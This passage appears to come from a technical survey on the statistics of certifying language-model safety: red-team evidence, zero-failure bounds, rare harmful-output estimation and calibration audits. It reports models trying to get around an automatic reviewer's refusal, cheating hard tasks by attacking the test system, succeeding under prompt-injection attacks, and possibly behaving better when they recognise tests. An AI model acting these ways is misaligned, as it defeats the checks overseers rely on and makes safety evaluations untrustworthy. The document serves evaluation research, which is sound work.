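The same formula covers a skilled red-team campaign, in which people or programs adapt their attacks to the model's answers. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign elicits harmful behavior from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so with an acceptably safe one. A campaign that finds no harmful behavior multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

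For q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, which Kaur chose for illustration, one campaign that finds no failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Two such campaigns divide them by 81, and three by 729. A clean answer to a fixed prompt, with failure rates of 0.001 if the model is unsafe and 0.0005 if it is safe, lowers the odds by only about 0.05%, so it takes roughly 4,400 clean answers to match one campaign. The campaign changes the odds more because finding nothing is unlikely if the model is unsafe and likely if it is safe, whereas a clean answer to a fixed prompt is likely either way.

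A failed attack campaign can be weak evidence even when the attack has a high success rate. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.85, a failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unacceptable by only a third, because the attack also succeeds against most acceptable models. If q₁ = q₀, it leaves the odds unchanged.

The same sampling laws apply to measuring q₁ and q₀. If a team runs its campaign ten times on models known to be unsafe and succeeds every time, then runs it ten times on models known to be acceptable and never succeeds, the results show only that q₁ is at least 0.74 and q₀ is at most 0.26, at 95% confidence for each. In the worst case within those limits, a failed campaign divides the odds by about 2.9 instead of nine. It would still provide as much evidence as about 2,100 fixed prompts, provided that the new model reacts to the campaign as the reference models did. Kaur notes that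 laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the resulting rates.

A campaign that finds no failures can be evidence that attackers of a given skill are unlikely to succeed, but it does not put an upper bound on the failure rate p over ordinary requests.

### One failure in a million requests

A service that handles a million requests a day can fail often even if its failure rate is low. The table shows how many trials without a failure are needed to establish each limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and how many failures a day that limit would still allow on average.

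| Clean trials | Upper limit on p | Failures per day permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 1,400 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 2,995,731 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Certifying p ≤ 10⁻⁶ takes about three million trials without a failure, or three days of the service's traffic. The model calls may be affordable, but somebody has to judge the answers, and at 30 seconds each, human graders would need about 25,000 hours. A stricter claim is that the chance of even one failure in a day is below 5%. Certifying it means showing that the failure rate is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which takes 58 million trials without a failure.

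The same arithmetic applies in aviation, where safety-critical flight software may be required to fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software exactly this reliable would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

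They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how quickly debugging reduces failures. In one experimental program, removing six bugs lowered the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

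The other way is to have three separately written programs vote. If each fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But nobody can verify that independence without testing for joint failures at that same rate. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. A developer who multiplies a chatbot's failure rate by the miss rate of a separate safety filter also assumes independence.

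Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the American one.

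*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineering mailing list in December 2025, calls this way of counting unrealistic because nobody builds a car without many precautions, and test miles should add to the confidence those precautions already justify. It concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove even then, and that confidence after the test depends heavily on confidence before it. Kaur's threshold τ also depends on prior confidence. Halving the prior odds O₀ doubles τ, but doubling it from 0.01 reduces the number of prompts needed by only 15%.

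### What current system cards support

Developers publish safety results for a new model in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several tests with no observed failures. In one, an automatic reviewer refuses to let the model run a command. Astra never tried to get around the refusal, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 5% of runs. In another, the model is given extremely hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking the testing system. Sol cheated this way in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI adds that the result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary".

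The upper limit that such a zero places on the failure rate depends on the number of runs. No failures in 100 independent runs would leave rates of up to 3% plausible, and none in 10,000 would leave 0.03%. A reported 0.0% may also be a small nonzero rate rounded down. In simulated office work, OpenAI gives Astra's rate of service disruption as 0.0%, and as 0.3% when the model also had instructions on when to ask the user for approval. Those instructions should make disruption rarer, so the difference may well be chance. If so, the 0.0% cannot exclude a rate of a few tenths of a percent.

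Some tests are larger. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. If all of them had failed in independent trials, the upper limit on the success rate would have been 0.17%. Some succeeded, and the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a behaviour never appeared in that many independent tasks, the upper limit on its rate would be about one in 18,000. Astra did show some misaligned behaviour there, with about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds than Sol. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of tests, which uses fixed prompts designed to break the model's refusals.

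Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, with 200 attempts per scenario. Even if all 200 attempts on one scenario were independent and failed, they would establish only that the success rate for that scenario is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. *Section 8*, a summary of part of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 97.84% of responses to prohibited requests were harmless. Estimating a rate of that size to two decimal places, at the same confidence level, would take about 32 million independent responses.

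Kaur reviewed nine older disclosures, published from 2023 to 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (the Gemini and Gemini 1.5 reports) and Meta. Kaur found exact counts of both harmful cases and trials for only one result, and no information on how strongly the trials were correlated.

### Objections to the arithmetic

The limits so far assume independent trials, but test suites often contain many variants of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the zero-failure limit rises from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur regards this correction as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets each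 family have its own failure rate and gives a limit of about 1.2% for the same numbers. If all variants in a family always gave the same result, the limit would be 13%.

An auditor can get independent results by drawing every request independently from the traffic of interest, even if many requests resemble one another. Repeated answers to one prompt are still correlated. In the Claude 2 test, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted harmful cases by prompt, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the published figures. In an adaptive campaign, a hundred probes that build on each other count as one trial.

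Test inputs also differ from real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The limit on the failure rate applies to real use only under an assumption linking the two, such as that no kind of request is more than c times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the test, and the limit becomes 3c/n. Developers can argue that their prompts are harder than normal traffic, as OpenAI does for many of its tests. That argument helps if the test covers every way ordinary requests cause failures. Kaur adds that a benchmark unlike ordinary use may still resemble real attacks, which is hard to check because there is no large public collection of real attacks.

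A larger sample does not help if the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them. A safe model and one that is safe only when tested would give the same answers, so by the two-hypothesis argument no number of test prompts can distinguish them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and OpenAI says that test recognition limits its alignment results too. Partial recognition is less damaging. If a model recognizes nine tests in ten and treats the rest like real use, the upper limit on the failure rate is 30/n instead of 3/n, though the auditor rarely knows the proportion. Tests built from real tasks, such as OpenAI's coding simulation, should be harder to recognize. OpenAI treats that simulation mainly as evidence about use inside the company, since outside users give the model different work.

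Suppose grading errors are random and a grader notices a harmful answer with probability s. The rate of detected failures is then sp, so a clean run shows only that p is below about 3/(sn). A grader who misses one harmful answer in five raises the limit by a quarter. False alarms make very large tests harder to run. Showing that p ≤ 10⁻⁶ requires about three million clean answers, and a grader who wrongly flags one in 1,000 would flag about 3,000 of them. People can recheck those 3,000, but this does not recover the harmful answers that the grader missed. To estimate s, the auditor needs answers already known to be harmful. If the grader catches 50 out of 50, the zero-failure formula implies that s is at least 94% for harmful answers of that kind.

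## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

If a model gives three million answers with no harmful output, an auditor can certify a failure rate of at most one in a million, but can't tell whether the true rate is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹². An auditor who wants to estimate the rate itself, or who can't collect three million answers, can make the failure artificially common, measure how often it then happens, and correct for the change. This can produce an estimate from a small fraction of the usual number of answers. However, the auditor would have to make assumptions about failures nobody has seen to get an upper limit as trustworthy as the one from the three million answers.

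Much of this research concerns a single prompt, with p as the probability that the prompt produces a harmful answer. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities it computes, so the same prompt run 100,000 times may produce 99,999 refusals and one harmful answer.

### The relative error of plain sampling

Suppose an auditor draws n independent answers and reports the harmful fraction. This estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rare event 1 − p is nearly 1, so dividing by p gives

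relative error ≈ √(p/n) / p = 1/√(np).

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the expected number of harmful answers in n samples is np. When np is far below 1, the estimate of p is nearly always zero. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 harmful answers, which means drawing ten million samples when p = 10⁻⁵. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say that a reliable estimate at this rate takes about a million samples, which corresponds to a relative error of 32%.

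### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a different distribution Q, called the proposal, under which the event is common. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then

p = Σ P(x)·h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x).

The last expression is an average over answers drawn from Q, in which each harmful answer has weight P(x)/Q(x). The auditor draws n answers from Q, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by n. Both P(x) and Q(x) are products of token probabilities, so anyone who can read those probabilities can compute the weights. If Q can produce every harmful answer that the model can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is p.

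The best proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal p, and one draw would be enough to find p. Building such a proposal is generally intractable, so auditors have to approximate it.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with a harmful list with probability 10⁻⁶ and with a harmful story with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, for a total probability of harm of 10⁻⁵. A good proposal might produce harmful lists 5% of the time and harmful stories 45% of the time, so that every harmful answer has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. About 500 of 1,000 draws are then harmful, and the estimate has a relative error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need 100 million answers to reach the same error.

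Now suppose the auditor knows how to provoke the lists but not the stories. As a precaution, they draw half the answers from the original model and half from an altered version that always writes a harmful list. Lists make up half of all draws, and each has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The probability of drawing a story is only 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, and each story has a weight of 2.

In 99.55% of runs with 1,000 draws, no story appears. The estimate is then about 10⁻⁶, ten times too low, yet the spread of the data suggests a relative error of only 3%. In nearly all the other runs, one story appears and the estimate jumps to about 0.002, 200 times too high. The average over all runs is still 10⁻⁵, so the method is unbiased, but an auditor who does one run will almost certainly underestimate the probability. Repeating the run would probably not expose the error, because 91% of the time no story would appear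 in any of 20 runs and their estimates would agree.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, would not detect it in the example, because it measures only how evenly the weights are spread across the answers the auditor has drawn.

An unbiased estimate guarantees a lower limit on p. The weights are never negative and the estimate has mean p, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds p/δ with probability at most δ. So p is at least δ times the estimate, with confidence 1 − δ, however poor the proposal. For example, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ shows with 95% confidence that p is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸. There is no matching inequality for an upper limit, because an unbiased estimate can be far too low nearly all the time.

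### Low-probability estimation in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, named the problem "low probability estimation". In their version, the model always outputs its top-ranked token, and p is the probability that it outputs a chosen token when the input is drawn at random from a precisely specified distribution.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions. The reference values come from running 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each model and distribution. Each method had roughly 2¹⁶ model calls, about 65,000, to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

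Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which needs no such input. Its main version records the model's internal activations on n random inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent, which lets it recombine them into n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token. If both parts contribute equally to the event, about 1/√p random inputs are enough, or about 32,000 for an event with p = 10⁻⁹.

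Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. On the four-layer model, the reported losses correspond to a typical error of about a factor of 5 for the better importance-sampling method and 9 for activation extrapolation, compared with about 14 for always guessing the same well-chosen number. Extra samples improved activation extrapolation only up to a point, because they cannot correct the error from treating the two parts as independent when they are not really independent.

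Searching for inputs can also fail, as in Wu and Hilton's example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can calculate that output's probability immediately by treating the hash as random.

The error factors above also make all the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods on the same benchmark without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, while activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high, especially for those events. Their own method, which approaches the event through a series of intermediate levels, was less biased. However,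 it relies on an assumed distribution of activations, and they traced some severe underestimates to errors in the tail of that distribution. An auditor who wants to certify that a rate is low may prefer a method that tends to overestimate it, even if that method is less accurate.

### Harmful answers from five language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from safety-trained models. They began with plain sampling on 313 undisguised harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The table shows how many requests led to a harmful answer when the model always chose its most probable next token, and how many did so at least once in 10,000 random answers.

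| Model | Most probable tokens only | At least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues created the proposal distribution for importance sampling by altering each model so that it complied with harmful requests more often. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the alteration expected to give the least variable estimates, then applied the same proposal to all of the requests. They report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴.

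Most estimates agreed well with those from the 10,000 plain samples per request. But at p = 10⁻⁴, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the plain-sampling estimate itself has a relative error of about 100%. If exactly one of the 10,000 answers is harmful, the exact 95% interval for p runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴.

The comparison also left out every request for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, which was 73% of them for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo. A request with p = 10⁻⁵ would be included only about one time in ten, and its reference value would then be at least ten times too high. Some published estimates are far smaller, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, and the plain samples cannot confirm or refute them.

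Angell and colleagues ran a similar test on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), using two of the models and 20 ordinary but leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest. In all these tests, another language model classified the answers, so p is the probability that this judge flags an answer. The method also needs access to the tested model's weights, which outside auditors often lack.

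### Reaching rarer events

Yang and colleagues also use an altered model as the proposal, but they can construct it without any examples of the rare event. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (2.6 billion), using more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ that depended on certain tokens appearing, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to build the proposal.

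The estimates were still coarse. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated runs typically came within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Yang and colleagues chose this measure because an average error can look small if the runs happen to miss the rare, very large errors. They could obtain reference values partly because they tested for particular tokens, whose presence is much easier to define than a harmful answer.

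Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of an altered one, but partway through generation they shift samples toward the answers that seem more likely to turn harmful. Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each representing 1% of the probability, and its internal activations suggest that two of them may turn harmful. The method might continue 50 copies drawn from those two answers, which together represent 2% of the probability, so each copy represents 0.04%. Another 50 copies, drawn from the remaining 98 answers, would represent 1.96% each. If one copy from the first group turns out to be harmful, it adds 0.0004 to the estimate.

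The method preserves each group's total probability, so the estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is useless. The auditor can also reuse the answers after changing the definition of harm, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may miss the new kind of harm. But harmful answers that begin like ordinary ones may get fewer continuations than under plain sampling, so this method can miss them too.

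### Adding up harmful branches

A lower bound on p can hold with certainty. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of any branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. If the auditor finds several distinct harmful branches, p is at least the sum of their probabilities.

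Harm is defined so that an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. The search can therefore stop at the first harmful token and count the probability of every continuation at once. It uses the model's activations to choose which branches to explore, and a bad choice can make the bound smaller but not false. Each harmful branch is a witness in the sense used for eigenvalues, except that it also has a known probability.

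The results in the table use a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and the standard level of randomness, with the model limited to its ten most probable tokens at each step. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, and the upper limits are the Clopper–Pearson limits calculated from that result.

| Model and subject of the prompt | Certain lower bound | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
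|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hacking Wi-Fi | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bank robbery | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.102 |

For Llama 3.2 and explosives, the upper and lower limits on p differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The lower limit alone would refute a claim that p is below 10⁻⁷, while plain sampling could need over two million answers to find one example. The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a small number of complete answers. A limit of 0.264 corresponds to about 12 clean answers, and 0.052 to about 69.

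The lower bounds do not show that Phi-4 is safer than Llama, since a small bound may only mean that the search performed poorly. Each bound also applies to only one prompt and one setting, and depends on the test for harm. In the experiments on explosives and Wi-Fi, the test counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms.

In principle, the same tree gives a guaranteed upper bound on p, which is 1 minus the total probability of all the complete answers the auditor has examined and found harmless. This is easy for a single-token answer, because the model outputs a probability for every token. But if an answer has 100 tokens, with two equally likely choices at each, there are about 10³⁰ possible answers. The auditor would have to examine 99.9% of them to prove that p is at most 0.1%, because an answer that begins harmlessly may still become harmful later.

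### From a sample of prompts to deployment

An estimate for one prompt may not apply even to a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each StrongREJECT request in 25 ways. The rewordings were not meant to defeat the safety training, yet they often changed the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19. An auditor interested in deployment therefore needs to know how p varies across prompts, and above all its highest value.

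In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried to predict the highest p among tens of thousands of prompts by measuring p for several hundred and extrapolating. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape for a transformed version of p, which implies that −ln p for the top one-in-n prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

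Suppose the top prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the top prompt in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The value of −ln p has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecast for p is about 0.002 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 0.017 for the top prompt in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the sample.

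"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports tests of this method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, using prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. Most tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the results were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability for any single prompt were within a factor of ten, 34% were too low, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and the average error describe the same set of forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

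Angell and colleagues later used their estimates of the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of a specific text. Using 30% of the reworded requests, they closely predicted the chance of meeting a high-risk prompt among the other 70%. They based this prediction on the observed distribution, without extrapolating its tail.

### What an upper limit would require

Importance sampling can certify an upper limit if the auditor knows a number W such that P(x) ≤ W·Q(x) for every harmful answer x. Summing over the harmful answers gives

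p ≤ W × (rate of harmful answers under Q),

and an ordinary test can bound the rate on the right. For the good proposal in the example, W is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If 500 of 1,000 draws are harmful, the rate under Q is at most 0.53 with 95% confidence, so p is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling would need about 100 million answers for an equally tight limit.

But W must cover every harmful answer, and the auditor can compute P(x)/Q(x) only for answers they have seen. An auditor who overlooked the stories would set W to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and certify a limit about ten times below the true rate. Drawing half the answers from the original model guarantees only W = 2, which gives no useful limit here. The 500 or so answers from the original model, none of them harmful, would still show that p is at most 0.6%.

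Without such an assumption, no proposal can do much better than a clean test in the worst case. Srivastava's hash function could scatter harmful answers at random, as it did harmful inputs, and no proposal would then make them easier to find. Importance sampling works in practice because real harmful answers share features, and an upper limit depends on assuming that all the important ones do.

The other methods would need different assumptions. Activation extrapolation requires the two parts of the activation to be independent. Parulekar and Liu's method requires the fitted distribution to be accurate far beyond the observed activations. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, that the tail has the Gumbel shape, and that the ten highest values already belong to that tail.

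Researchers can test these assumptions where they have reference values. Angell and colleagues tested them for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, and Yang and colleagues down to 10⁻⁹ for specially chosen events. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled, but left testing the fit of the tail separately for each forecast to later work. Such a test could reject the Gumbel shape if the observed values depart from it. It could not rule out a separate trigger that appears in one prompt in 50,000, because 98% of samples of 1,000 prompts would contain no example of it.

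## Certifying calibration and accuracy curves

Certifying a whole curve usually takes more data than certifying a single number, such as a failure rate, to the same precision. Every answer in the sample helps to estimate a failure rate, but an answer collected at one point on a curve may be of little use for estimating the others. The increase in data is large for calibration, which compares a model's accuracy with its stated confidence at every confidence level. It is smaller for curves that plot accuracy against the number of attempts, because the same answers can be used to estimate many points.

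### Calibration error and smoothness

Suppose a model gives each answer a confidence s between 0 and 1, and let η(s) be the share of answers with confidence s that are correct. A calibrated model has η(s) = s at every level, so it gets 90% of its 90%-confident answers right. The calibration error is the average absolute gap,

CE = average of |η(s) − s|,

over the confidences that the model produces. Measuring it requires labels, meaning answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

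A model rarely gives two answers exactly the same confidence, so auditors usually sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. In each bin they compute the absolute difference between average accuracy and average confidence, then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

Binning can hide errors. Suppose answers with confidence near 0.9 are always right if the fourth decimal of the confidence is even, and right 80% of the time if it is odd. The gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.1 everywhere in this range, but the positive and negative gaps cancel in any ordinary bin, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. An auditor could check the fourth decimal, but for any given sample, a finer pattern would go undetected. *T-Cal* (2022) proves that no test can reliably detect miscalibration if the only assumption about the curve is that it is continuous.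 The usual extra assumption is that the gap η(s) − s has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, called the smoothness constant.

### Labels drawn at random

Suppose the auditor labels m random answers and uses B bins of equal width, with about m/B labels in each. Within a bin, the gap varies by at most L/B. If the gap changes sign within a bin, its positive and negative parts cancel, making the estimate too low by at most about L/B.

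The second error is noise. For a model that is wrong a fraction p of the time and has confidence near 1 − p, each label has a variance of about p, so the average in a bin is typically off by √(pB/m). In a bin with no real gap, this noise always raises the estimate because the absolute value makes negative errors positive, so averaging over many bins does not remove it.

The total error is about

L/B + √(pB/m).

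More bins reduce the first term and increase the second. The two are equal when B = (L²m/p)^(1/3), and each is then (Lp/m)^(1/3). Setting this equal to ε gives

m ≈ Lp/ε³.

The number of labels is the product of L/ε bins and p/ε² labels per bin. For p = 0.05, L = 1 and ε = 0.02, with all constants set to 1, the auditor needs 50 bins of 125 labels, or 6,250 in total. For ε = 0.01, the auditor needs 100 bins of 500 labels, or 50,000. Keeping the sum of the two errors below ε would take roughly seven times as many labels.

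Wang proves that no method using random labels can improve on the exponent 1/3 in the worst case, provided that enough of the confidences lie near 1 − p. (Wang writes ε for the error rate, which is p here, and δ for the precision.) Binning can still be improved by a logarithmic factor, so the claim that no estimator can beat the rate at all is slightly too strong. In *On Estimation of Lᵣ-Norms in Gaussian White Noise Models*, Han, Jiao and Mukherjee (2017) studied the closely related problem of estimating the average absolute value of a smooth function from noisy observations. Their estimator replaces the absolute value near zero with a polynomial and has an error of order (n·ln n)^(−1/3), where n corresponds to m/p.

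In practice, nobody knows L, and a finite sample cannot establish it. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, avoid the problem by changing the model. They add a small random perturbation to each confidence, which guarantees that η is smooth. A perturbation of about 1/64 limits its slope to 32 and hardly affected classification performance on three tasks. Even so, they needed about ten million labels to certify the calibration error to within 0.01 to 0.02. The formula Lp/ε³ gives a similar number, about eight million, for ε = 0.01 and L = 33, with the largest possible label variance, ¼, in place of p.

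Ciosek and colleagues also tested ordinary binning on four artificial curves whose calibration error they knew. It did very well on three, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data they added.

Rounding every confidence to one of ten fixed values would make the smoothness assumption unnecessary. Certifying the rounded model to within 0.01 would take about 10·p/ε² = 5,000 labels when p = 0.05. The certificate would apply only to the rounded confidences, which may be less useful.

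### Labels at chosen confidence levels

An auditor can run the model on many unlabelled questions, see its confidence in each answer, and then pay for labels only at selected confidence levels. Wang gives the error of this active approach as about √(p/m), so that

m ≈ p/ε².

With p = 0.05, that is 125 labels for ε = 0.02 and 500 for ε = 0.01, and the number no longer depends on L. The method uses half its labels to determine whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level. Once the auditor knows these signs, the calibration error can be written without absolute values, as an ordinary average in which the noise from different levels cancels.

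The two-hypothesis argument shows that every method needs at least this many labels, up to a constant. But Wang's proof that this number is enough is incomplete. It assumes that smoothness keeps the gap η(s) − s from staying near zero over a wide range of confidences, but L only limits how fast the gap can change and does not force it to change. A nearly calibrated model may have tiny gaps everywhere, which leaves every sign uncertain. For ε = 0.02, Wang's recipe would spread about 62 labels over 50 levels, and with about one label per level it could determine the sign only where the gap exceeds about 0.4. The figures of 125 and 500 are best read as the numbers of labels needed when the signs are already known.

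Wang's experiment does not settle the matter, because the three models it tested were easy cases. On MMLU, 2,000 chosen labels gave errors between 0.008 and 0.009, close to the predicted √(p/m). But all three models were overconfident almost everywhere, so the signs were hardly in doubt. Llama-3.1-405B had an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 84%, and this 12-point difference accounts for its entire calibration error of 0.118. The difference between average confidence and accuracy also accounts for the other two models' entire calibration errors.

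Choosing which questions to label also helps when estimating plain accuracy. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and gets the other half right 50% of the time. An auditor who knows which half is which can put nearly all the labels on the uncertain half, and needs only a third as many labels as random sampling would for the same precision. This strategy is called Neyman allocation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) approximates it without knowing the variances in advance, and came close to the ideal allocation on several benchmarks with 70 labels. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) chose questions using a model that takes less compute to run, and found that this model can be smaller than the one under test. These methods reduce the variance, but the number of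 labels needed still grows as 1/ε².

### Detecting miscalibration without measuring it

Wang also describes a threshold of about 1/p labels, below which miscalibration is undetectable. The threshold is the number of labels m at which the error √(p/m) equals p. For p = 0.05, about 20 labels are enough to start detecting a gap as large as the error rate, such as when a model reports 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 125 labels, and measuring an arbitrary smooth curve to that precision takes about 6,250 random labels.

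Detection also becomes harder when the auditor does not know the shape of the miscalibration. For a two-class problem with a Lipschitz curve, *T-Cal* proves that the smallest error ε a test can detect with m labels shrinks only as m^(−2/5), so m grows as 1/ε^2.5. Halving ε multiplies the number of labels by 5.7, compared with 4 for a uniform shift and 8 for measuring the error from random labels. The failure probability δ again adds only a factor of order log(1/δ), according to *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024).

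By these formulas, Wang's slogan that better models are harder to audit holds only if the auditor wants a precision ε proportional to the error rate p. With ε = p/2 and L = 1, random labelling takes 3,200 labels at p = 0.05 and 320,000 at p = 0.005. If ε stays fixed, a lower p reduces the number of labels.

### Benchmark gains and the calibration floor

Wang calls (Lp/n)^(1/3) the "verification floor" of a benchmark with n questions, meaning the smallest difference in calibration error that the benchmark can resolve. Wang's main text gives a floor of 0.028 for MMLU, but the stated inputs (L = 1.4, p = 0.16 and n = 14,042) give 0.025, which is also the value in Wang's appendix. A floor of 0.025 is about four times the corresponding floor for accuracy, rather than nearly five times.

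Wang lists 11 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks and finds that the typical claimed gain is below the floor for seven of them. The table shows these seven, with L = 1. The last column adds the floor for accuracy, calculated with Wang's formula 2√(p(1 − p)/n).

| Benchmark | Questions | Typical gain | Calibration floor | Accuracy floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, one subject | 250 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.084 | 0.045 |
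| BBQ, one category | 500 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.084 | 0.041 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.112 | 0.041 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.136 | 0.071 |
| WinoGender | 720 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
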